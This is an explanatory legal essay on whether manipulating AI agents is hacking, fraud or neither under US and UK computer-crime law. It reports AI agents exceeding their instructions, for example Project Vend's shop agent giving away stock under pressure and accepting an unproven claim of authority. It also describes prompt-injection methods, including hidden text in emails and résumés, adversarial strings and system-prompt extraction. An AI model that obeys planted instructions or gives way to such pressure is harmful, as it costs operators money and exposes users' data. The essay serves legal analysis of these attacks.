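# Is manipulating an AI agent hacking, fraud or neither?

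## What manipulating an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act (send, pay, delete, buy) as well as answer. The model alone only produces text, by repeatedly predicting the next fragment from the text so far. Software around the model turns that text into action. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes a loop in which the software prompts the model, uses the output to choose and run a function, and puts the result into the next prompt. An agent handling a refund might go round the loop three times, to look up the order, send the money and write to the customer.

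People can talk AI agents into doing things that nobody in charge of the agents approved, such as paying out money or disclosing files. It is not obvious which law, if any, this breaks. Legislatures have generally written separate offenses for breaking into a computer and for lying to a shop clerk. Manipulating an agent looks a little like each, because an agent is a computer but people manipulate it by talking to it.

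### The people involved

The operator is the person or firm that deploys the agent and sets its instructions and powers. The user is the person the agent works for in a given session. The manipulator is whoever gets the agent to do something the operator or user did not approve. One person can fill two of these roles. When a shop puts a refund agent on its website, the shop is the operator and the customer is the user. A customer who tricks the agent is both user and manipulator. In an office, the employer may be the operator, an employee the user, and the manipulator a stranger who has never opened the program.

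Operators give an agent its standing instructions in a system prompt, which describes the job and its rules in ordinary prose. They can also set limits outside the model, in conventional software. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains the difference by comparing the agent to a customer-service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but deals with outsiders, some of whom lie, for instance by claiming that a refund never went through. A sensible employer assumes that some of the lies will work and has the payment system cap what any one worker can give away, and OpenAI recommends the same for agents. A customer's message can't change a cap in the payment software, but it may lead the model to exceed a cap that is written only in the system prompt.

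### One stream of text

An operator's system prompt reaches the model as text, in the same stream as the customer's messages, the web pages the agent opens and the emails it processes, so it does not bind the model as code binds an ordinary program. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. Careless programmers used to paste whatever a visitor typed straight into a command, so a visitor could type a command of his own and the database would run it. The fix was to send the visitor's text separately, in a form that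 the database can never execute. David C argues that language models may never have as complete a fix, because they don't distinguish data from instructions and only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). If a recruiter's software asks a model to score a résumé, and the résumé contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate, the model receives both requests as text and either may shape its answer.

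Developers label each passage with its source and train models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, and the user's messages above a web page. The labels help, but the model receives them in the same stream as the text they label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by its label.

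How often manipulation succeeds depends on the model and on where the hostile text appears. In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases around personal assistants with access to a worker's files and email, and ran them on five models. The attacks succeeded in 40% of cases against the most resistant model and 75% against the least. Text planted in the agent's own instruction files worked on average 69% of the time, text in emails about 60% and text on web pages 38%.

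Defenders have done much better in some later tests. The programmer Simon Willison, who keeps a log of such attacks, records a public challenge in which people made about 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an assistant by email, and all of them failed. In July 2026 an outside firm, commissioned by the AI developer Anthropic, made 720 attempts on three of Anthropic's newest models inside its coding tool, all of which also failed. But Willison's log also includes successful attacks from that month. One researcher used a web page to extract a user's name, city and employer from Anthropic's chat application, and another found that hidden instructions in a Word document could copy themselves into new documents through Microsoft's assistant. OpenAI said in December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Better engineering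 will probably make the legal question arise less often, but it will still arise.

### Injection, jailbreaks and plain lies

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. It is direct when the manipulator types it to the model, and indirect when he places it in material the model later processes, such as a web page, a résumé or an email. Indirect injection reaches systems the manipulator has never directly interacted with, and NIST points out that the victim is often the user.

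A jailbreak is a prompt by which a user gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse, such as a recipe for a dangerous drug. The user bypasses the developer's rules about content, whereas a customer who injects instructions into a refund agent bypasses the shop's rules about refunds. One prompt can do both. Rababah, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, complained that people use "injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected the same year that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had wrongly classed jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks". A manipulator who wants money or a file, rather than forbidden content, does not need a jailbreak in this narrow sense.

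Manipulating an agent does not always require a prompt injection. Suppose a shop instructs its agent to refund lost parcels, and a customer falsely claims that a parcel was lost. If the agent pays, it has followed its instructions exactly. Keeping data and instructions in separate channels would not have prevented the refund, and a human clerk might well have paid it too.

In practice, the boundary between injecting and lying is blurred. In *Prompt Injection Hacking*, the lawyers Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden text aimed at screening software. The researchers counted all of this text as injection, but more than 90% of it contained no commands, only invented skills, jobs and credentials like those in ordinary résumé padding.

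There is some evidence that models treat commands and statements of fact differently. Wei and colleagues tested three hostile web pages that differed only in phrasing. The most resistant model in their study checked a command against other sources but accepted a plain statement of fact. Three pages are too few to establish a general rule, but the result fits OpenAI's experience that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people by misleading them. Filtering out such attacks is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model. On that definition an injection is a form of deception, while on David C's account it exploits the way a machine processes text. The legal dispute involves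 much the same choice between deception and technical exploitation, so the word "injection" cannot settle it.

### Five test cases

Five invented cases make the choice easier to examine. Four concern a shop's refund agent that is allowed to pay up to $200. The limit is set only in the system prompt, so the payment software would send a larger sum if the agent ordered it. The other case concerns an assistant that handles an office worker's email.

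| Case | What the manipulator does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| False story | A customer lies that a parcel never arrived | Pays $150 |
| False authority | A customer poses as the shop's manager | Pays $900 |
| Nonsense string | A customer enters meaningless characters | Pays $900 |
| Hard bargain | A customer uses only true statements and persistence | Pays $900, against its instructions |
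| Hidden email | An outsider sends an email containing invisible text | Forwards a confidential file |

The false story is the only refund case in which the agent stays within its limit. The shop lost $150 to a lie, and the agent did what the shop set it up to do.

In the false-authority case, the customer lies about who he is and uses the lie to give the agent an instruction. Something close to this happened in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which the company let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop for its staff. During a vote on a name for the shop's chief executive, another AI agent, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had backed one option. Claudius accepted the count, then announced that a member of staff had been elected as the actual chief executive. The organizers had to take back control.

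The nonsense string contains no story and no claim of authority, and a human clerk who received it would ask the customer what he meant. Attackers find such strings by using a computer to search for characters that push a model toward a chosen output. NIST notes that some strings found on one model also work on others. Rababah and colleagues distinguish these attacks, which adjust individual tokens, from attacks that rely on meaning and persuasion.

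Hard bargaining has the best record outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported that in the first phase of the shop experiment, staff cajoled Claudius over chat into issuing many discount codes and giving away goods, including a tungsten cube. Anthropic later appointed the AI chief executive partly to stop this. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive still approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. According to the Wall Street Journal's account in the AI Incident Database, when the newspaper's reporters took over the testing, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 they had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". Anthropic suspects that many of these failures stem from training the models to be helpful. Some of the testers bluffed, and Anthropic had invited them all to try, so these episodes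 are not pure examples of hard bargaining. They do suggest that an agent may give in to pressure that a shopkeeper would easily resist.

In the hidden email case, unlike the refund cases, the manipulator is not a user, and the user may never see the text that manipulates the agent. NIST gives almost the same example, a model in an email program that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. Researchers have found the weakness in commercial products, as with the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's office assistant. Criminals have tried it too. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email-security company Sublime Security observed in October 2026. The messages contained a fake invoice for about $88,000, meant for a company's financial controller, and invisible instructions for any AI agent that processed the controller's mail.

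### The candidate answers

The manipulator may have hacked, meaning that he used a computer, or some part of it, without permission. He may instead have committed fraud by deceiving the person or firm behind the agent, with the agent serving only as the channel. He may have done both, since one act can break two laws. Or he may have done neither, leaving the operator with some other kind of complaint, or with no complaint except about its own agent. The answer may differ among the five cases.

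Whether the law treats manipulation as hacking, fraud or neither determines what a prosecutor or an injured shop must prove, and which penalties and remedies apply. Security researchers and customers who merely haggle could fall under a broad definition of hacking, and a narrow definition of fraud could miss the customer with the nonsense string.

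## Who accesses the computer when an agent is talked into acting?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Three of its offenses might cover someone who manipulates an AI agent.

| Offense | What the person must do | What must come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsection (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorization, or exceed authorized access | He obtains information from a protected computer |
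| Subsection (a)(4) | Do the same knowingly and with intent to defraud | He furthers the fraud and obtains something of value |
| Subsection (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, information, code or command | He intentionally causes damage, without authorization, to a protected computer |

Authorization is permission to enter a computer or a part of it, and almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. Prosecutors can charge all three offenses, and injured companies can sue. A company that sues must prove, among other things, a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, according to the law firm Cooley's client alert *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

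A person does not himself violate (a)(2)(C) or (a)(4) unless he accesses a computer. Congress did not define "access", and courts have disagreed about its meaning. In 1996 the Kansas Supreme Court held under state law that a man had not accessed a telephone company's computers when he dialed them up and reached the password prompt. In 2000 a federal court in Iowa read the term much more broadly, so that anyone who sends an email accesses every computer that handles it along the way. The US Supreme Court came closer to the Kansas view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), where it described access as entering a computer system or a part of one.

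A hacker who logs in with a stolen password is clearly the one accessing the computer. It is less clear who accesses it when someone manipulates an agent, because the agent enters the system itself, using permissions that its operator or user gave it.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on who accesses a website when a user's AI agent visits it. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to such agents (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). Nobody had manipulated the agent. It did what its users asked, and Amazon, whose website it visited, brought the complaint. Any conclusion about manipulators therefore has to be inferred from the ruling.

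The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon tried other technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter. When neither worked, it sued in November 2025 under (a)(2) and the equivalent California statute.

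On March 9, 2026, Maxine Chesney, a federal district judge in San Francisco, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's systems while the case went on. She found strong evidence that the agent entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this distinction to *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's social-media accounts in one place. Facebook users gave it their passwords, and it caused promotional messages to go out through Facebook. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. The court held that Facebook could withdraw permission even if its users still gave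 theirs, so Power's use of the site after the letter was unauthorized access.

Perplexity appealed, arguing that none of its computers had ever accessed Amazon's, a point that *Power Ventures* had hardly addressed. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order that same month (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and heard argument in June. Stockopedia's report of the hearing quotes Judge Eric Tung as saying, "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to walk in.

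On August 4 the court sided with Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith, writing for all three judges, described how the Assistant works. The browser runs on the user's machine and fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot of the page and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser contacts Amazon again, so Perplexity's servers never exchange messages with Amazon's.

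As a fallback, Amazon argued that Perplexity had accessed its computers by using the Assistant as a tool. The court held that the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help, and that receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not by themselves amount to entry. The Assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read that word to mean a person. Smith wrote that however advanced the Assistant might be, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

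*Power Ventures* did not prevent this conclusion, because Power's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. The court in that case had also focused on authorization and assumed that Power had accessed Facebook, as Ropes & Gray notes. Smith instead compared the Assistant with the browser extension in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), which passively collected data that had already reached the user's computer. A district court had declined to treat that as access. The Assistant did more than the extension, but neither company's servers contacted the website's servers.

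The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. They reasoned that if Perplexity had broken in, its customers might be criminals for helping it, and that Congress had written the CFAA to stop computer hacking.

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case on August 18, according to Yona (2026). The court refused on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. The suit continues, because the panel's ruling concerned only a preliminary injunction and assessed Amazon's chance of winning. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the judges did not decide whether Amazon's ban had removed anyone's authorization. They accepted that a company with more control over its agent, or with servers that contact a website directly, might be accessing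 the site itself. They left Amazon free to restrict its users through its terms of service and to bring other kinds of claims. HaystackID adds that they did not rule on a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

The path that messages take is a weak reason for so large a difference. If Perplexity moved the browser from the user's laptop to its own data center, the user might not notice, but the access might become Perplexity's. In comments under McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman predicts that courts will scrutinize what each provider does to help its users, to see whether it has crossed an "undefined and currently invisible line".

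Some weeks before the ruling, another law professor had proposed a different test in *AI Agents and the CFAA*. Kerr (2026) argues that someone who uses another person's password shares that person's authorization if, and only if, he is acting as that person's agent. He compares this to a man giving an employee his house key so the employee can feed the man's pets. Wu (2026) similarly argues that an AI agent carrying out a user's task has the user's access rights.

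### Typing to the agent

In the four refund cases, the customer types into a chat window on the shop's website. His browser exchanges messages with the shop's server, so he accesses that server under any definition. He has permission to do so, because the shop put the chat there for customers. But the money comes from the payment software, and the agent, not the customer, sends that software the order to pay.

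*Amazon v. Perplexity* supports two answers to whether the customer has accessed the payment software as well. The court treated an agent as a tool and its user as the person who accesses. The customer uses the refund agent, so on that reasoning he accesses the payment software through it, as Comet's users accessed Amazon. But the court also gave weight to the fact that Perplexity's instructions reached Amazon only through someone else's machine. The customer's words likewise reach the payment software only through the shop's machine, which suggests that he hasn't accessed it. The shop also owns and instructs the refund agent, whereas Comet ran on the user's computer and followed the user's instructions.

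A prosecutor may not need to settle who accessed the computer. The customer accessed the shop's system merely by using the chat, and the CFAA also covers exceeding authorized access, which it defines as using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that one is not entitled to obtain or alter. The question then becomes which parts of the system were closed to the customer, and whether a limit written in a system prompt can close off any of them.

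Liability also depends on the subsection. Subsection (a)(2)(C) requires the customer to obtain information, but he wanted $900. Subsection (a)(4) covers anything of value, so it suits the refund cases better, but it requires an intent to defraud. The customer who lied about his parcel and the one who posed as the manager plainly had that intent. The hard bargainer made only true statements and seems not to have had it, so (a)(4) would probably not apply to him even if he did access the payment software.

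### Planting text

The outsider in the hidden email case sends a message but never opens the assistant or logs in to anything. On the Iowa court's view, he has still accessed the office's mail server, because the server handled his email. That view is harder to maintain if access means entry, since a mail server accepts messages from strangers much as a letterbox does. A manipulator who hides his text on a web page has an even stronger argument that he did not access the user's computer, because that computer contacts his server, not the other way around.

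*Amazon v. Perplexity* appears to help a person who manipulates an agent by planting text for it to read. Perplexity saw screenshots of the user's browser and sent instructions throughout the task. EFF, a digital-rights group whose brief the court praised, reads the ruling as saying that even this did not give Perplexity the kind of control that counts as access. Someone who plants one passage and sees nothing of what follows has much less control.

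*Ignore Prior Instructions*, which Khanna wrote as a Cornell undergraduate, concludes that the CFAA has a gap here. It sets out the problem more directly than the law firms' alerts, which deal with willing users. Khanna starts from *Van Buren*, in which the Supreme Court asked whether the gates to an area of a computer were up or down for the defendant. He argues that a person who plants text passes through no gate. The attacker puts words in his own web page or email, which the agent has permission to read, and the agent then goes through each gate with valid credentials. The attack therefore succeeds although, strictly, nobody has exceeded his access. Khanna adds that the attacker never accesses the system directly, and that an agent cannot have the intention the offense requires.

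The last point is the easiest to answer, because nobody proposes to prosecute the agent, and the manipulator has the intent a prosecutor would need to prove.

The reply to the rest is that criminal courts have long treated a person who acts through an unwitting instrument as if he had done the act himself. In *R v Michael*, an English case of 1840, a mother gave a nurse a bottle of laudanum, a form of opium, and called it medicine for her baby. The nurse put it aside, but a five-year-old child found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges held the mother guilty of murder. Lawyers call the child an innocent agent.

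Congress put a version of the rule into the federal criminal code at 18 U.S.C. § 2(b). A person who willfully causes an act is punishable as the main offender if the act would have been a crime had he performed it directly. This fits the hidden email case well. The outsider caused the assistant to open the worker's mailbox and forward the confidential file, and he would have committed the offense in (a)(2)(C) if he had done that himself. The assistant's valid credentials do not help him, because § 2(b) treats the act as if he had performed it.

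Kerr's test, which he framed for people who share passwords, leads to the same conclusion by different reasoning. If an agent has its user's authorization only while it works for her, it loses that authorization when it forwards her files to a stranger on the stranger's orders. Whether this is the right view of a tricked agent depends on how deception affects permission, which is a separate dispute.

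Khanna's argument also seems too broad, because it would excuse attacks that are commonly called hacking. In SQL injection, a visitor types a command into a web form. The visitor usually has no password to the database, but the website passes the command along under its own valid credentials. Khanna himself quotes Kerr's view that this is unauthorized and illegal.

There is also a precedent for planted text. In 2005 Samy Kamkar put code in his own profile on the social network MySpace. When logged-in users viewed the profile, their browsers ran the code, which added him as a friend and copied itself into their profiles. It spread to more than a million accounts in about a day. Kamkar had not broken into anyone's account, and each browser had its owner's credentials. He pleaded guilty to a felony under the California statute that Amazon later sued under. A guilty plea under state law does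 not settle how the CFAA applies, and Kamkar planted code, not ordinary prose, but his case shows that prosecutors sometimes bring charges even when the defendant did not personally get past an access barrier.

The California statute is easier to apply to planted text because it defines access to include instructing a computer or causing input to it, and it separately forbids causing a computer to be accessed without permission. The Ninth Circuit held that this wider wording did not help Amazon, since the user was still the person who accessed Amazon or caused the access. In the hidden email case, by contrast, the worker caused no such access. She asked for help with her mail, and only the outsider wanted the file sent out.

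Some doubt remains under federal law. Section 2(b) governs criminal guilt, so a company suing under the CFAA may not be able to rely on it. A defendant would also cite the Ninth Circuit's deliberately narrow reading of "access", together with the rule of lenity. But the judges adopted that reading partly to protect ordinary people who use an agent for their own shopping, and a manipulator who turns the agent against its user has no claim to that protection. The innocent-agent reply looks stronger than the gap argument in a criminal case, though the gap may be real in a civil suit.

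### Damage without access

Subsection (a)(5)(A) does not require access, so a prosecutor who used it could avoid the argument about gates. Khanna doubts that it applies either, because ordinary language hidden in a web page may not be a "program, information, code, or command". But the list includes information, and an English sentence is information whether or not a model treats it as an order.

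The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the provision to ordinary messages in *Pulte Homes v. Laborers' International Union* (2011). A union had clogged a builder's phone lines and inboxes with thousands of calls and emails. The court let the builder's claim for damage go ahead but rejected its claim for unauthorized access, because the builder allowed anyone to call or email.

Khanna also asks whether a person who puts text on a web page has knowingly caused a transmission to a protected computer when the agent's own decisions come in between. But the offense is worded so that the damage has to be to a protected computer, not the transmission. The text travels across the network when the agent fetches the page, and the manipulator planted it on the page for that purpose.

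The harder requirement is damage, which the CFAA defines as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs, systems or information. Khanna lists hidden texts that security researchers have found in circulation. They include commands to delete backup directories, comments meant to make an agent leak credentials, and full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Deleting backups is clearly damage. Whether leaking credentials counts is doubtful, because the originals are unchanged. A federal court in Seattle held in 2000 that copying trade secrets impaired their integrity even though the files had not changed, but many later courts have disagreed. The payment is even harder to treat as damage, because the money is gone but the computer works and its records are accurate.

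The five test cases mostly resemble the leak and the payment. The worker's confidential file is still in her mailbox, and the shop's books correctly record a refund of $150 or $900. A prosecutor might answer that the agent itself was damaged, because a system that takes orders from a stranger has lost its integrity. The agent recovers when the conversation ends, but that would not matter much, since the builder's inboxes presumably recovered too. The argument is most plausible for the nonsense string, which makes the agent malfunction in the ordinary sense. It fails for the false story, because there the agent followed its instructions exactly.

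Even then, the manipulator must have intended the damage, and a customer who wants $900 may not care what state he leaves the agent in. The subsection would apply more easily to hidden instructions that copy themselves from one document to the next, because they alter the documents and their author intends them to. A researcher made instructions do this through Microsoft's assistant.

### Causing a computer to perform a function

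A person can commit an offense under section 1 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 without anyone having entered a computer. He commits it if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, or to enable someone else to do so. The intended access must be unauthorized, and he must know that it is. Under the Act, a person secures access to data if, by causing a computer to perform a function, he alters or erases the data, copies or moves it, uses it, or has it output from the computer.

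An early case resembles the refund examples. A man went back to the wholesale locksmith where he had once worked, and while the sales assistant was away he keyed an instruction into the shop's computer that gave him a 70% discount. The trial judge stopped the case, ruling that the section covered only people who use one computer to get into another. In 1992 the Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that a person could also commit the offense by using a single computer directly.

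This wording covers the hidden email even without the innocent-agent rule. The outsider causes the office's computer to process his message. He intends it to send him a file, which counts as having data output, and he knows that nobody entitled to control the file has agreed to that. The assistant's use of the worker's credentials is no defense, because the Act requires the outsider himself to have consent. The assistant's actions are also unlikely to break the chain of causation, because they are not the free and informed choice of another adult, which English courts generally require.

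This simple approach is also broad. Every customer who types to a refund agent, honest or not, causes a computer to perform a function, and every refund uses the payment program. Liability then depends almost entirely on whether the access was unauthorized and whether the customer knew it. The customer who posed as the manager presumably did so because he knew that customers could not approve a $900 refund. The hard bargainer asked for the same sum and the agent said yes, and he may honestly have believed that the shop's agent could agree to it.

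## Are a model's instructions a barrier the law protects?

A customer who talks a refund agent into paying $900 has permission to use the chat. He commits an offense under the CFAA only if he goes beyond that permission and enters a part of the shop's system that was closed to him. The shop will argue that its system prompt closed off refunds above $200. Whether an instruction to a language model can do that depends on the legal test for closing off part of a computer, and American courts and scholars have proposed several.

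### Intended functions, gates and speed bumps

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed many of the computers it reached. Prosecutors charged him under an early version of the CFAA. Morris had accounts at several universities, and he argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, which that version of the offense did not cover. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. His program had entered other computers partly through flaws in a mail program and a user directory program. The court reasoned that he had not used either one "in any way related to their intended function", since he had exploited the flaws to gain access instead of sending mail or looking up users.

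This reasoning suits programs with a narrow purpose. A refund agent is there to handle refund requests, so a customer who asks for money is using it for its intended function, even if he lies or asks for too much. The nonsense string falls outside that function, because shops don't provide a chat for strangers to enter characters chosen to make the model misbehave. The hidden email also seems far from email's function, which is to tell the recipient something. But designers often don't state a program's purpose, and users can't always tell an unusual use from a forbidden one.

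The Supreme Court took another approach in *Van Buren*, the 2021 decision that described access as entry. Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to look up a license plate for a man who had paid him. His department allowed officers to search the database only for police work. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access only when he obtains information from a part of the computer that is closed to him, such as a folder or database. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so he had not exceeded his authorized access, whatever his reason for the search.

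In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical limits on access count as a lowered gate, or whether limits in contracts and policies count too.

Five years earlier, in *Norms of Computer Trespass*, Kerr had proposed an answer that distinguished real barriers from speed bumps. A password is a real barrier because the computer's owner uses it to check that a visitor has a right to enter. A newspaper's limit on free articles, which a reader can reset by clearing cookies, only slows people down. The $200 limit looks more like the newspaper's, because it doesn't verify anyone's identity and is only as reliable as the model's adherence to it.

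### Kilovaty's argument

The law professor Ido Kilovaty has made the fullest argument that a model's safeguards count as a barrier the law protects. His paper *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime* (2024) mostly concerns jailbreaks that yield malware or bomb-making instructions, but if his reasoning is right, much of it would also apply to manipulating a refund agent.

He starts from the claim that safeguards are code, and writes that every generative AI system has code that separates permitted content from forbidden content. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024), Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar describe a less uniform mechanism. A filter first discards user messages that make requests the provider does not want to serve. Software then combines the message with the system prompt, the model writes an answer, and another filter checks the answer.

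The filters are ordinary code, but the system prompt is written in English. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests comes from training, in which its developer adjusted a vast quantity of numbers, none of which is itself a rule. A court could still call all of this code because it all affects what the machine does. But the customer's messages also affect what the machine does, so by the same reasoning they are presumably code too, and the customer has merely supplied code to a program the shop had set up to receive it.

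Judges may be reluctant to treat English as code. Albert and colleagues recall a 2008 hearing in which the Massachusetts transit authority tried to stop some MIT students from giving a talk on how to ride the subway for free. The authority relied on subsection (a)(5)(A), the damage offense. The judge observed that the subsection lists "information" alongside "program", "code" and "command", which are technical words, and this suggested to him that Congress meant "information" technically too. The case settled without a written opinion on the point, and the students' audience was human, so the remark is only weak evidence of how courts would treat prompts. But it does weaken the argument that an English sentence falls under (a)(5)(A) simply because it is information. Albert and colleagues add that a defendant could invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to argue for the narrower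 reading. They note that a court might respond that a prompt operates a machine and is therefore less protected than ordinary speech.

Kilovaty then argues that bypassing code is unauthorized access. He reads the gate in *Van Buren* as a technological one, which goes further than the Court did, and concludes that a user who knowingly gets past a safeguard has gone through a closed gate. He recognizes that Kerr's speed bumps are a difficulty, and asks how good a safeguard would have to be to count as a real barrier and whether anyone would understand a new AI system well enough to say. He suggests that courts may need a different approach to authorization that considers the user's intent and how harmful the resulting content is.

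That would be a large change to the statute, since whether a password protects a file does not depend on how dangerous the file is. It would also do little to help the shop, because a $900 refund is not harmful content.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, are much more doubtful that the CFAA helps AI developers. They focus mainly on whether developers can enforce the conditions they attach to their models, and they conclude that the CFAA offers "limited recourse". They also report that researchers have found many easy ways past existing guardrails, and that guardrails become easier to bypass as models become more capable and customizable. In Kerr's terms, these guardrails sound like speed bumps.

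However, the weakness of guardrails is not a very reliable basis for a legal rule. Some models released since then have withstood hundreds or thousands of attempts, and it would be odd if the same prompt were lawful against one version of a model and criminal against the next. A four-digit password is also weak, yet guessing it is plainly unauthorized. The better objection to Kilovaty is that a password separates people who may enter from people who may not, whereas a content safeguard applies to everyone who uses the chat. The safeguard therefore resembles a rule about what visitors may do once inside, and *Van Buren* held that breaking such a rule is not enough to exceed authorized access.

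Kilovaty then argues that a user who gets forbidden content has obtained information from a computer, as subsection (a)(2)(C) requires. He thinks it makes little difference whether the information was already in a database or the model generated it on the spot. Courts have read "obtains information" generously, and Albert and colleagues note that looking at data is probably enough. But a person exceeds his authorized access only if he obtains information "in the computer" that he is not entitled to, and *Van Buren* refers to information located in particular areas. A recipe that the model composes on request was not located anywhere beforehand. The argument is stronger when the model repeats something that was already there, such as its system prompt, a customer's records or a passage it memorized in training.

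Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers own what their models produce, and suggest that developers may be selling little more than computing time. That makes generated text look less like property someone has taken, but it doesn't defeat Kilovaty's point, because the CFAA protects information whether or not anyone owns it. The CFAA can treat the offense as a felony when the information is worth more than $5,000, but as Kilovaty himself points out, it isn't clear what a bomb recipe is worth.

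Intent is the easiest requirement for a prosecutor to prove. Kilovaty gives the example of a model that refused to write a social-media post encouraging drunk driving until researchers added a string of letters and symbols designed to manipulate it. Nobody types such a string by accident, and the same is true of the nonsense string in the refund case and of invisible text in an email. Intent would be harder to prove against the hard bargainer, whose messages look like those of any stubborn customer. According to Albert and colleagues, good motives would not help a defendant whose intent is clear, because courts ask only whether he meant to get in, not why. A researcher who tests a system without permission is therefore in the same position as a thief, although the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute researchers acting in good faith.

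### Does a model have separate areas?

*Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty 2025), the longer version of the argument, describes the offense as exceeding authorization. In this view, a prompt injection gives the user access to parts of the AI that its developers did not open to him. This fits ordinary users better than the claim that they had no authorization at all, but it works only if a model can be divided into such parts.

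Albert and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty. Someone who has no permission to use a model and breaks in to query it has plainly accessed a computer without authorization. Most people who manipulate a chatbot do have permission, so the legal result depends on whether the chat box, the system prompt and the underlying model count as separate areas of the computer. The examples in *Van Buren* involve ordinary office computers and do not settle this question.

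They find two readings in the opinion. In some passages, a person exceeds his access by entering an area that his permission does not cover. On this reading, a user who types into the chat box doesn't enter such an area, because he never leaves the chat box. They compare him to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into telling him a secret. The thief has done something wrong, but he hasn't broken in. Hackers who trick employees over the phone do much the same, and their legal risk rarely comes from the CFAA.

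Other passages require only that the person obtain information located in an area that is off limits to him, not that he go there. On that reading the thief at the door might be liable, because the secret was in a room he could not enter. The phrase "off limits" is also vague enough to cover a password, a filter or a clause in the terms of service. Albert and colleagues conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

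The way a model receives text favors the first reading, at least for a user who extracts a system prompt. By the time the user asks about the prompt, the software has already placed it in the same stream of text as his messages, so the model does not have to fetch it from behind a gate. He is asking to see an earlier part of a conversation he is in, which the operator wanted to keep from him but did not separate from the rest. The prompt may also be stored in a file on the operator's server, and a person who broke into the server to copy that file would have entered a closed area.

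If the agent needs credentials that the user lacks to look up customer records in a separate database, however, those records are in another area on any sensible reading. The remaining question is whether the user is responsible for the agent's access to them.

Albert and colleagues also consider the view that a language model is a more powerful kind of database, with no internal areas. They think this view would widen liability, but it might narrow it instead. If the whole model is one area and the user has permission to access it, he can't have entered a part that was off limits.

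In the hidden email case, a prosecutor does not need to show that the model's instructions are a barrier, because the worker's mailbox has a password and the outsider never had permission to open any part of it. The dispute is about who entered the mailbox. Whether the instructions count as a barrier matters much more for the refund customers, because the shop has invited them in.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

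Kilovaty compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a web form. Kerr considers SQL injection illegal, and Kilovaty argues that the law should treat prompt injection the same way because it also makes a system do what its code normally prevents.

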